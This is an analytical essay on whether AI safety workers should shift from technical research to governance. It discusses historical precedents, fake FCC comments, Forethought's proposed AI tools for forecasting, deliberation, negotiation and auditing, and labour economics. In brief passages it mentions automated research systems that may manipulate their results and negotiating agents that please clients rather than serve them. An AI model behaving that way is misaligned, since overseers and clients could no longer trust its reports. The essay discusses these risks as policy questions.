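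The letters may not have won converts. Moriyama (2022), in *Empire of direct mail*, credits conservative marketing with persuading voters, but a Democratic strategist quoted in Post45's *Organized Discontent* (2022) said direct mail was for "the already committed". The Republicans' lead did not last either. In 2004 Viguerie said Democrats had basically erased it that year, according to NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* (2004). Still, the first side to use the new tool in this case kept its advantage for years, longer than the contest model of lobbying would suggest if both sides can buy the same software on the same day.

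### Twenty-two million comments

The internet also made it very easy to comment on a proposed federal rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

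Internet providers paid marketing firms more than $4 million to gather support for repealing net neutrality, and those firms produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. The Attorney General found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. On the other side, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student's total was close to that of the paid industry campaign, years before ChatGPT was released.

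Mass commenting probably didn't require agencies to hire proportionally more readers, since they have to address arguments rather than count comments. But finding out what the public thinks requires checking which comments are real, and that takes much longer. The New York Attorney General published her findings on fake net neutrality comments in May 2021, too late to inform the Federal Communications Commission, which had repealed the rules more than three years earlier.

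### Tools that could not write

None of these technologies could write a message or judge one. Diplomats still wrote the telegrams, and consultants still wrote the letters that mailing computers printed. More messages therefore meant more work for people, unless they ignored some. Language models can do much of the writing and judging, as the AI-written letters to state legislators and the British government's consultation tool showed.

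If an office's mail grows fourfold and a person has to handle every message, the human work also grows fourfold. If a model can handle 95% of the messages alone, the human work instead falls to a fifth of what it was before the increase (4 × 0.05 = 0.2). Growth in mail once kept staff busy, but with such a model most of them could have nothing to do. So the survival of political jobs through earlier changes is weak evidence that they will survive this one.

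The choice of cases also makes political jobs look safer from past technologies than they were. Ambassadors and congressional aides are easy to study because they still exist. Telegraph operators and the clerks who copied letters by hand have almost disappeared, although governments once depended on both. Tasks like theirs, which turn one text into another, most closely match the summaries and first drafts that junior policy staff write today.

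Some of the delays in adopting earlier technologies may not recur. A telegram to Japan was too expensive for everyday business in the 1870s, while a government office can now get a language model with software it already buys. Satow's experience suggests that even a cheap tool can go unused for years if nobody in charge wants to use it, but a department under pressure to save money has a strong reason to use one.

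This history also can't support Premise 2, that AI will affect politics and research differently, because both fields kept growing. Scientists adopted the telegraph, the computer and email too, and there are far more of them now than in 1860.

### What should happen again

Offices give less weight to messages that take little effort to send. This should carry over to AI, because the discount depends on the sender's effort and not on who or what writes the message. When email arrived, personal letters kept more of their value than copied ones. AI now makes personal letters easy to produce as well, so offices have reason to discount them too.

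People who work far from headquarters are also likely to lose some of their discretion. London could stop Parkes because it could reach him before he acted. The director of an advocacy group could use a model to read every lobbyist's notes overnight and send each lobbyist new instructions by morning. The lobbyists would keep their jobs but make fewer decisions. If Lindsey is right about ambassadors, the director should be careful with this power, because a senator's aide has little reason to confide in someone who only passes on messages.

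## Proposals to speed up governance with AI

Some people in AI safety want to speed up the automation of governance work. The best-developed case comes from Forethought, the research organisation that published Vaintrob's warning about slow adoption in government. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some uses of AI would reduce the risks from AI, and that deliberate effort could make those uses available sooner. The examples include forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification and alignment research, so its case doesn't depend on either governance or technical work being harder to automate.

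### Why a few months could matter

Companies will build the most profitable tools without help, but money and skilled people take time to reach every good idea. Forethought therefore thinks extra effort could bring a popular application forward by weeks or months, and a neglected one by many months or even years.

Using AI to speed up governance tools could change which technology comes first. Suppose AI systems that can run AI research unaided are expected in 24 months, and a tool for verifying an agreement to slow such research is expected in 27. Speeding up the tool by four months would make it available a month before those systems.

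Forethought suggests collecting training data, writing tests that developers can train against, building software around existing models, and persuading companies or governments to devote computing power to the right applications. Sometimes the main obstacle is only a poor interface or a bad reputation. A small group can often do this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may take agreement among rivals. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses the worry that speeding up applications would also speed up AI in general.

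Forethought recommends that about 30% of people working on existential risks focus on these tools now, and thinks the share could later exceed half. This competes with the advice to move into governance. Forethought argues that people in politics compete for a few influential positions, while people who build tools can work in parallel. The 30% figure is a guess. Forethought also seems to overstate the contrast with politics for tools aimed at legislators, because someone still has to get time with a legislator's office to persuade it to try one.

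Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines the specific tools the organisation has in mind. These tools have three aims, and the evidence for each aim is very different.

| Aim | Example | What people still do | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster analysis | Forecasts on demand | Ask the question, act on the answer | Forecasting contests |
| Better agreement among people | Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept | Give opinions, criticise drafts, vote | Trials with several thousand people |
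| Bargaining by AI agents | Two agents settling the terms of an audit | Set the goals, approve the deal | A few narrow tools for legal disputes |

### Forecasts, scenarios and track records

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for understanding events, including one for forecasting. A user might ask it whether AI rules in Texas will get tougher next year. The system would turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether the governor will sign an audit requirement into law by December. It would then look up how often similar bills had passed, search for recent news and give a probability. Models already forecast well in contests, and developers can train them further on the score from each resolved question.

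The scenario tool would let a user describe a situation and a possible action. Models would play the main actors, and another model, the "game master", would decide the result of each move. The system would run the story hundreds of times and look for turning points. Forethought admits that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a biased game master would distort every run. More runs wouldn't correct that bias. GPS-Bench had a similar problem, because its simulated coalitions changed with the agents' instructions.

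Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions about people and organisations from public information. An AI tool could do this for news stories by comparing each one with a database of past statements, finances and interests, then listing possible motives with the evidence for each. A reader could click on a report that a company supports a safety bill and see, for example, that the company's smaller rivals would bear most of the cost. But the most important facts are often private, and organisations might choose more carefully what to reveal once they knew that software was analysing all of it.

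Other tools would help people decide what to believe. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on how societies share information, proposes notes that correct misleading claims, highlights on manipulative wording, track records for public figures, and links from claims to their original sources. Bots already write some of the notes on the social network X, where a note appears only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful.

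The highlighting tool would be expensive for a single reader. In an hour, someone might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each. If the tool calls a model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens, the hour requires:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

Forethought estimates the cost at a dollar or more, possibly hundreds. That is too much for everyday reading but trivial for a briefing that goes to 100 senators.

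Software that scores every group's past claims could affect political work more than the other tools. An aide trusts a lobbyist partly because her figures have been right for years. The software would let an unknown group show that it was reliable too, but it would not give the aide a reason to tell that group a secret.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-tested tool for reaching agreement is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five people:

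1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
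6. The system writes new statements using the criticisms, and the members rank them.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule for the simulated election that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members would prefer a compromise, and the model has written three slightly different versions of it. If the system counted only first choices, each version might get one vote, and a statement that only two members liked would win.

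### Fifty-six to forty-four against amateurs

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

The machine's lead over the amateur human mediators is modest. Its statements were longer, though people still endorsed them more after an adjustment for length. The human mediators also could not revise their work after criticism, which might have helped them a lot. In other trials, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but saw no clear difference between the two in summarising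 the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The procedure also brought groups closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, the same as if one person changed sides in every five such groups. The score didn't change when people only read each other's opinions.

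The AI may not account for all of the convergence. An exploratory analysis found that views converged in much the same way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Private opinions and a well-drafted compromise might be enough to bring views together, whether a human or an AI writes the draft.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total, most of them recruited through an online research platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which is about using AI to help more people take part in deliberation, describes them all as a representative sample, but only the 200 people in a virtual citizens' assembly were representative. The assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. The share of its members who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but their views on Brexit didn't change.

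Both of the system's models were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so a current model might do better. More importantly, the results might not hold when agreement requires concessions. Participants could endorse a statement about prisons without losing anything, whereas the groups behind SB-53 had to give up third-party audits.

No independent team seems to have repeated the trials with human participants. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the method with small models and used other models to score the statements. Writing 50 candidates produced almost the same score as writing one (15.55 and 15.54, where lower is better), and a simpler method did better throughout. But no people rated these statements, so the results are weak evidence about whether a group would accept them.

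### Disagreement about the goal

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they believe a fair process produced it.

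Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that designing such a system involves hidden choices about what deliberation is for. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. The first gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and the second gets 5 from everyone. A system that maximises the average picks the first, while one that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. A human mediator also has to make this choice, but the members can ask her about it and object.

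Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose some of this, since members who write to a machine in private don't get to know each other. That loss hardly matters in a one-off consultation, but for a coalition that has to hold together through a year of amendments, it could matter more than the quality of the first statement.

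### When models deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the remaining constraint and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. The evidence for AI representatives is much weaker than the evidence for AI mediators.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. On standard measures of how people argue, such as respect and giving reasons, the agents did about as well as humans. But their initial views were roughly a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. Discussion then pushed the agents' views apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer together. Giving the agents different personas didn't fix this.

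Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the arguments agree to a similar extent about what to do. Suppose two people's ratings of the arguments have a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of the policies have a correlation of 0.3. The gap is 0.5, and the index for that pair is:

1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0

The score would be 1 if there were no gap, and a group's score is the average over all pairs. Discussion raised the agents' scores only slightly, mostly on practical questions and less on ethical disputes. A minister who read one of these transcripts might be impressed and not notice which views were missing.

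Flechtner includes the Habermas Machine among systems that assume models can combine different views on their own. This seems unfair, because people supply the opinions, criticise the drafts and vote. The criticism fits AI representatives much better. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) supports the criticism of AI representatives, even though a reasoning task with a right answer should be easier for models than a political dispute.

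### Bargaining through AI agents

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI agents that negotiate for people. Each side would tell its own agent what it wants. The agents would communicate with a neutral system that can receive both sides' private information without disclosing it, and then bring back a proposed deal.

Suppose a developer and a safety group are negotiating how long to delay an audit requirement. The developer needs at least six months, and the group would accept up to 12. If both tell the truth and the neutral system picks the midpoint, they get nine months. If the group claims that eight is its limit, the midpoint falls to seven. But if the developer also claims to need ten, the system finds no deal, even though both sides would have accepted any delay from six to 12 months. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove every reason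 to lie without losing some good deals.

It also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably pursue its client's real interests instead of pleasing the client. It suggests starting with questions like what temperature to keep an office.

The tools now in use are narrower. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution, which covers mediation and arbitration) reports that mediators use AI to summarise documents and generate settlement proposals, and warns that they may lose their own skills. *Promoting Better Dispute Decision-Making with an AI Tool Built on RPS Theory* (2026) presents RPS Coach, an assistant for people involved in disputes. The American Arbitration Association comes closest to automation. According to Trend Hunter's *AI Arbitration Decision Engines*, it has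 launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on written records alone. The parties have to opt in, and people oversee the process. This is very different from negotiating a law, where many of those affected haven't agreed to take part.

Treaties also need verification. Forethought imagines two parties hiring an AI auditor that reads one side's confidential records and answers a fixed set of questions for the other. The auditor's copy of the data is then deleted. A developer could use this to show a foreign government that no training run had passed an agreed limit, without revealing how it trains its models. The auditor would have to recognise forged records, and Forethought considers the technology difficult. It suggests legal, financial and supply-chain audits as early uses.

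### The work that consent protects

If these tools work, they weaken premise 2 beyond analysis and drafting. A model from 2022 was slightly better than trained amateurs at finding words that a divided group will accept, which looks like a typically human skill.

The participants' part is harder to automate than the mediator's. Tessler and colleagues report that a round on one question took about 15 minutes. With 1,000 participants, a human mediator would have to read about 65,000 words of opinions, which takes more than four hours at 250 words a minute. A current model could read them almost instantly, though the team tested only small groups. At 15 minutes each, the participants would still spend 250 hours in total, and if they didn't take part themselves, the result would no longer be their agreement.

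So the claim that governance resists automation is partly right, but it applies more to people's participation in decisions than to their jobs. A coalition of six groups needs six people with the authority to agree. It may not need a professional to draft the text, although someone probably still has to persuade them to join.

People can also consent to a deal with very little involvement in it. A director who tells her agent to accept any delay under eight months has made a decision, but that one instruction approves hundreds of possible deals and leaves the negotiating to the agent.

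### Tools for every side

Forethought concedes that tools for understanding events could help bad actors at least as much as they help society. Lobbying groups and developers can buy the same forecasts, so in the contest model of lobbying, the weaker side would be no better off.

Tools for reaching agreement are different, because a deal can be better for both sides than a deadlock. In the audit example, both the developer and the safety group gain from any delay between six and twelve months. But a deal can harm people outside the negotiation. AI companies could use a confidential channel to agree to slow down, or to plan how to defeat a safety law. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies and even coup planning among the possible harms.

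Its answer is to choose the safer versions and develop them openly. It adds that someone will almost certainly build these tools anyway. This is a reason to influence their design, but it also limits the benefit of speeding them up, which lasts only until the tools would have arrived without help. The case for speeding up development is therefore stronger for tools with few paying customers, such as those for diplomacy and confidential monitoring, than for commercial negotiation software.

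### Whether people will trust them

A forecasting system can earn trust by publishing its track record. An AI mediator is harder to trust, because a party that dislikes a proposal can't easily tell a biased compromise from a fair one. A coalition negotiating rules for AI companies would also have good reason to refuse a mediator that Google built. Anthropic handed over Petri to avoid a similar problem.

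The existing evidence on trust comes from easy cases. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and often endorsed them anyway, but the statements were not binding. The Germans who accepted AI proposals for wind turbines rated an arrangement in which officials gave final approval. People could also trust the tools too much. Forethought warns that users who don't know where a system performs poorly may make bad decisions, and wants developers to publish its failures.

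Adoption also depends on people inside institutions. Forethought points out that a tool that would help an organisation can still go unused unless a particular person is willing to stake their reputation on it. Some tools may also need new laws, for example to give an automated auditor continuous access to an agency's records. Finding such people and passing such laws is governance work, and the tools can't do much of it until people trust them.

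## How to divide human effort when automation is partial

Even if AI takes over technical research before governance work, it doesn't follow that researchers should change jobs. That conclusion also requires that people should work where AI will not soon replace them, and that one more person in governance does enough good to justify the move. Economic reasoning can support or undermine the first of these. Comparative advantage may favour leaving a field that AI does well, but people may be worth most in a field where AI does almost all the work.

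### An AI that is better at both jobs

The party that gives up the least other work to do a task has a comparative advantage in it. Suppose a person can produce 1 unit of research or 1 unit of policy work in an hour, while an AI can produce 10 units of research or 2 of policy work. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of research for each unit of policy work. The person gives up only 1, so she should do the policy work.

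Suppose a safety organisation has ten hours of the person's time and ten of the AI's, and needs ten units of policy work. The table shows how much research it can also produce.

| AI's policy work per hour | Research if the person does the policy work | Research if the AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 100 | 60 |
| 20 units | 100 | 105 |

Once the AI produces 20 units of policy work an hour, the person should switch to research. The AI finishes the policy work in half an hour, giving up 5 units of research, and she produces 10 units of research in the time she would have spent on policy work. This holds even though the AI is ten times better than she is at research, because it is twenty times better at policy work.

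Nobody has measured these ratios, and they must differ greatly between tasks. With current models, the ratio may already be closer to 20 than to 2 for summarising bills, while the models may contribute almost nothing to getting a rival group to sign a letter. A researcher who changes fields and ends up writing summaries could be moving into work that is easier to automate than the work they left.

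### When AI labour is almost unlimited

With 10,000 hours of AI labour instead of ten, and an AI that produces 2 units of policy work an hour, the organisation gets 100,000 units of research if the person does the policy work and 99,960 if the AI does. Giving the policy work to the person still adds 40 units, but they are now 0.04% of the total. They are probably also worth less, since the organisation will have done its most promising projects first.

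Todd told 80,000 Hours that once AI can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips. A company with that much labour would lose almost nothing by assigning a few thousand AI workers to policy. Human effort would then matter only for work that AI can't do or that other people won't accept from it.

AI labour could stay scarce for some tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves, within its economic model, that people keep doing an essential physical task if replacing them would take more computing power than will ever exist. This gives little reason to expect that people will keep doing policy analysis, because writing a memo takes very little computing power.

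Safety groups might also run short of AI labour while AI companies have plenty. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving and now works at METR, told Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that a company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself or charge outsiders more than they could pay. Comparative advantage would still be a useful guide for a nonprofit in that position.

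How long the advantage lasts matters too. Fortune (2026) reports the economist Pascual Restrepo's view that workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large but temporary wage premiums when its abilities advance in sudden leaps. Someone who spends two years retraining for governance could finish after the premium has disappeared.

### The last 1% of a job

The example above treats research and policy work as separate products, but tasks within a job often depend on each other. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. Economists call production with this kind of dependence O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

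*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which output is the product of the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others. Suppose an alignment researcher has ten hours to run experiments and judge what they mean, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. If she splits her time evenly, the output is 5 × 5 = 25. If an AI runs the experiments, she can spend all ten hours on judgement.

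| Who runs the experiments | Quality of experiments | Quality of judgement | Result | Gain from one more hour of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Weak AI | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Adequate AI | 5 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Excellent AI | 50 | 10 | 500 | 50 |

The researcher should ignore the AI while it is weak, since using it lowers the result. When its quality passes 2.5, she should hand over all the experiments at once. As the AI improves further, each hour of her judgement is worth more, until an AI can judge as well as she can. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They add that when tasks depend on each other, exposure scores, which simply add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

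Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expects safety researchers to spend less time carrying out projects themselves and more time directing automated researchers. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he says they will have to define projects clearly enough to hand them over and judge thousands of results, some of which the AI may have manipulated. Few people can do that well, and most of them are already alignment researchers, which is a good argument for staying in technical research.

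Todd extends the argument to the whole economy with the Epoch simulation, in which wages don't crash if people are still needed for just 1% of tasks. He compares this with farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a few per cent of people in rich countries, while other work grew to become nearly the whole economy.

His example of bank tellers is less reassuring. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that teller employment rose for another 20 years. Then customers began banking on their phones and stopped needing the branches. The last human part of alignment research could disappear in the same way if companies found a way to build safe models that didn't require anyone to judge the experiments.

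Todd says he doesn't know whether wages would keep rising or fall. *GATE* (2025), which appears to describe the same Epoch model, acknowledges that it uses a single fixed number for how human and AI labour complement each other. It also leaves out laws that could reserve some work for people, such as judges. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that even where AI eventually takes over every task, the human share shrinks only slowly in the long run, yet wages stagnate. People could therefore keep some tasks for a long time without earning more for them.

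### Who gains from the work that remains

Partial automation doesn't help everyone in a field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two office jobs in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. If automation affects alignment researchers as it did accounting clerks, fewer of them will be needed, but each one's work will be more valuable. The best researchers should then stay, while an average one might be right to leave.

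People can also lose a task that they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm may give AI such a task when AI already does the steps on either side. Suppose a person can do one step for $5 and an AI for $8, but explaining the work to the person and returning it to the AI costs another $6. The AI is cheaper overall, at $8 against $11. This probably threatens human work in research more than in politics, because many research steps follow one another on the same computer, while a bill has to pass through people's offices anyway.

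Partial automation can raise the value of policy workers too. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the economists Freund and Mann estimate that if AI took over all processing and analysis of records, average wages would rise in occupations that do a lot of it, because workers would have more time for coordination and negotiation. A policy analyst who is good with people could gain as much as a researcher with good judgement. Partial automation therefore favours people in either field who are good at the tasks AI doesn't do, and gives no general reason to prefer one field.

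### Starting early on what takes years

Some projects take a long time however much labour is available. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that there might be only about a year between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. She suggests asking what AI will be "most comparatively disadvantaged" at when that year begins, and starting on that work now. Her examples include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and making the idea of a US–China treaty to slow AI familiar enough for leaders to consider it. AI might help work out the terms, but she expects that people from both countries would still have to meet, agree and ratify them.

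Suppose a treaty needs 36 months of persuasion and 12 months of analysis, and that 30 months from now AI will be able to do the analysis in a week. An organisation that does the analysis first and then starts persuading will take 48 months. One that starts persuading people immediately can leave the analysis to the AI and finish in 36. But diplomats will want to know early whether anyone can verify the treaty, so some of the analysis can't wait.

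Hobbhahn similarly expects AI to speed up thinking at AI companies far more than it speeds up changes to their norms, which typically take months or years. A safety method that needs a large share of a company's computing power also needs support from its executives, while every other team wants the same chips. Winning that support is political work, but a respected technical researcher inside the company is probably better placed to do it than an outside advocate.

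Cotra thinks that if the companies' plans to use AI for safety research fail, the most likely reason is that the companies won't assign enough AI labour to it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. More human researchers would do little to fix that. A law or an agreement between companies might fix it, though Cotra warns that an agreement could break antitrust law, and that regulators would need to be able to tell safety research from other research to enforce a legal quota.

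By contrast, she thinks funders should consider supporting work that AI does well. More than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to salaries when she gave the interview, but if AI became very good at mathematics, for example, a funder could buy far more mathematical safety research than before. So a foundation could sensibly put more money into technical research while advising people to do something else.

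Lead times don't favour governance work in general. A briefing for next month's hearing has a short lead time, while secure hardware for data centres may take years to develop.

### The case that political will is the constraint

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, would want more advocates even if AI couldn't do any research. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026), he argues that companies and governments aren't applying safety measures that experts already know about. For instance, governments still don't require DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended it for years.

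He supports this with several figures:

- About 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and he counts roughly three who push for safety at some cost to themselves.
- Of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI, one contained the word "takeover".
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, at first estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He later raised the second figure to about 19%.

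Segerie's count of UN submissions was misleading. A commenter had a language model read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but maintained that less than 1% discussed extinction or human disempowerment. Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgement of the value of an agreement, which is much greater than the value of one more advocate for it.

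Segerie, who discloses that he is an advocate, would like US AI governance to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. He mentions automation only near the end, writing that "we can automate the research, but not the consensus". The Habermas Machine trials are some evidence against this, because a model's drafts helped small groups to agree. But those groups had already chosen to take part, and the problem Segerie describes is that most senior officials have never discussed the subject.

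Segerie's ratio relies on a count by Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. He estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He based the estimate on public job titles and didn't publish the list of names. He also had a stake in the conclusion, because his group was struggling to get funding.

Green-Lowe argues that governance research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are, just as a full-time surveyor is useful on a building site with 1,000 workers but not to two people building a house. By his count, one more advocate increases the total by 1.8%. To do as much good, one more researcher would have to make every existing advocate 1.8% more effective, which seems unlikely when there are already about 200 researchers.

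He compares two kinds of governance work. He thinks that good alignment techniques may spread without much advocacy, since developers want models that follow instructions, whereas policies that restrict developers need people to advocate for them. If he is right, an alignment researcher who moves to a governance think tank to write papers is joining the kind of governance work that already has too many people.

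### Campaigns that backfire, and laws that need engineers

Advocacy can do harm, for example by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. The policy writer Dean Ball worries about bad early regulation, and Segerie attributes their disagreement mainly to Ball's much lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can push people into racing to build AI or founding new AI companies. Segerie answers that AI policy is already partisan and that advocates now have specific requests to make. The first answer is weak because an issue that is already partisan can become more partisan.

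A failed research project usually wastes only time and money, while a clumsy meeting can make a policymaker's office unwilling to meet with other groups. So advocates could do good on average even if adding another inexperienced one would do harm.

The evidence Segerie cites also suggests that persuasion is slow. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and he concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. He takes this as a reason to have many more meetings, but it also means that each hour of advocacy may achieve little.

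Others doubt that research has stopped being a constraint. One commenter was sceptical that current best practices are enough. Another pointed out that models which keep learning after release could make many existing tests useless, and laws requiring those tests would then protect nobody. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but thinks that applying today's measures would provide the data needed to learn where they fail.

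A lack of technical answers could also become the constraint later. If a serious accident suddenly made governments willing to limit AI, they would need a way to check that other countries were complying. Segerie thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. If he is wrong, better methods will require technical research that takes a long time, and people should start it before the political will exists.

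### Different people, different answers

Comparative advantage also applies between people. Suppose Ana could produce 4 units of research or 2 of advocacy in a month, and Ben could produce 1 of either. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 units of research for each unit of advocacy, while Ben gives up only 1. If the field needs both kinds of work, Ben should do the advocacy.

A commenter on Segerie's essay reached much the same view. He thought a fair share of researchers outside the top tier should move to advocacy, provided they were competent at it and had a chance to do it. If Ben freezes in meetings and officials don't invite him back, he produces no advocacy. Segerie thinks the required skill is lower than people assume and that technical people can learn it, especially alongside colleagues who know the institutions.

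Interests can change too. Todd tells the story of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, tried several kinds of policy work, and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He chose a success story, so it is weak evidence of how often such moves work. But a researcher would learn more about her fit from trying advocacy for a few months than from any general ranking of the two fields.

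### Hard to automate and not worth doing

A task can resist automation and still achieve very little. For example, an advocate might spend every evening at receptions that no AI could attend and never meet anyone who influences a bill. People may even keep doing some work because nobody would gain enough from automating it.

A person's work may be worth more in the field that AI automates more. Suppose that over the next few years AI will take over 10% of what a particular person would do in governance and 70% of what she would do in research, and that the value of her work falls in proportion. If her governance work is worth 1 unit today and her research is worth 5, her work would then be worth 0.9 units in governance and 1.5 in research, so she should stay in research.

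With these numbers, automation changes the answer only if her research is now worth between one and three times as much as her governance work. If it is worth less than that, she should already have moved, and if it is worth more, she should stay. If AI complements her research, the remaining 30% becomes more valuable and the range narrows. If AI helped so much that her research lost no value, automation would give her no reason to move.
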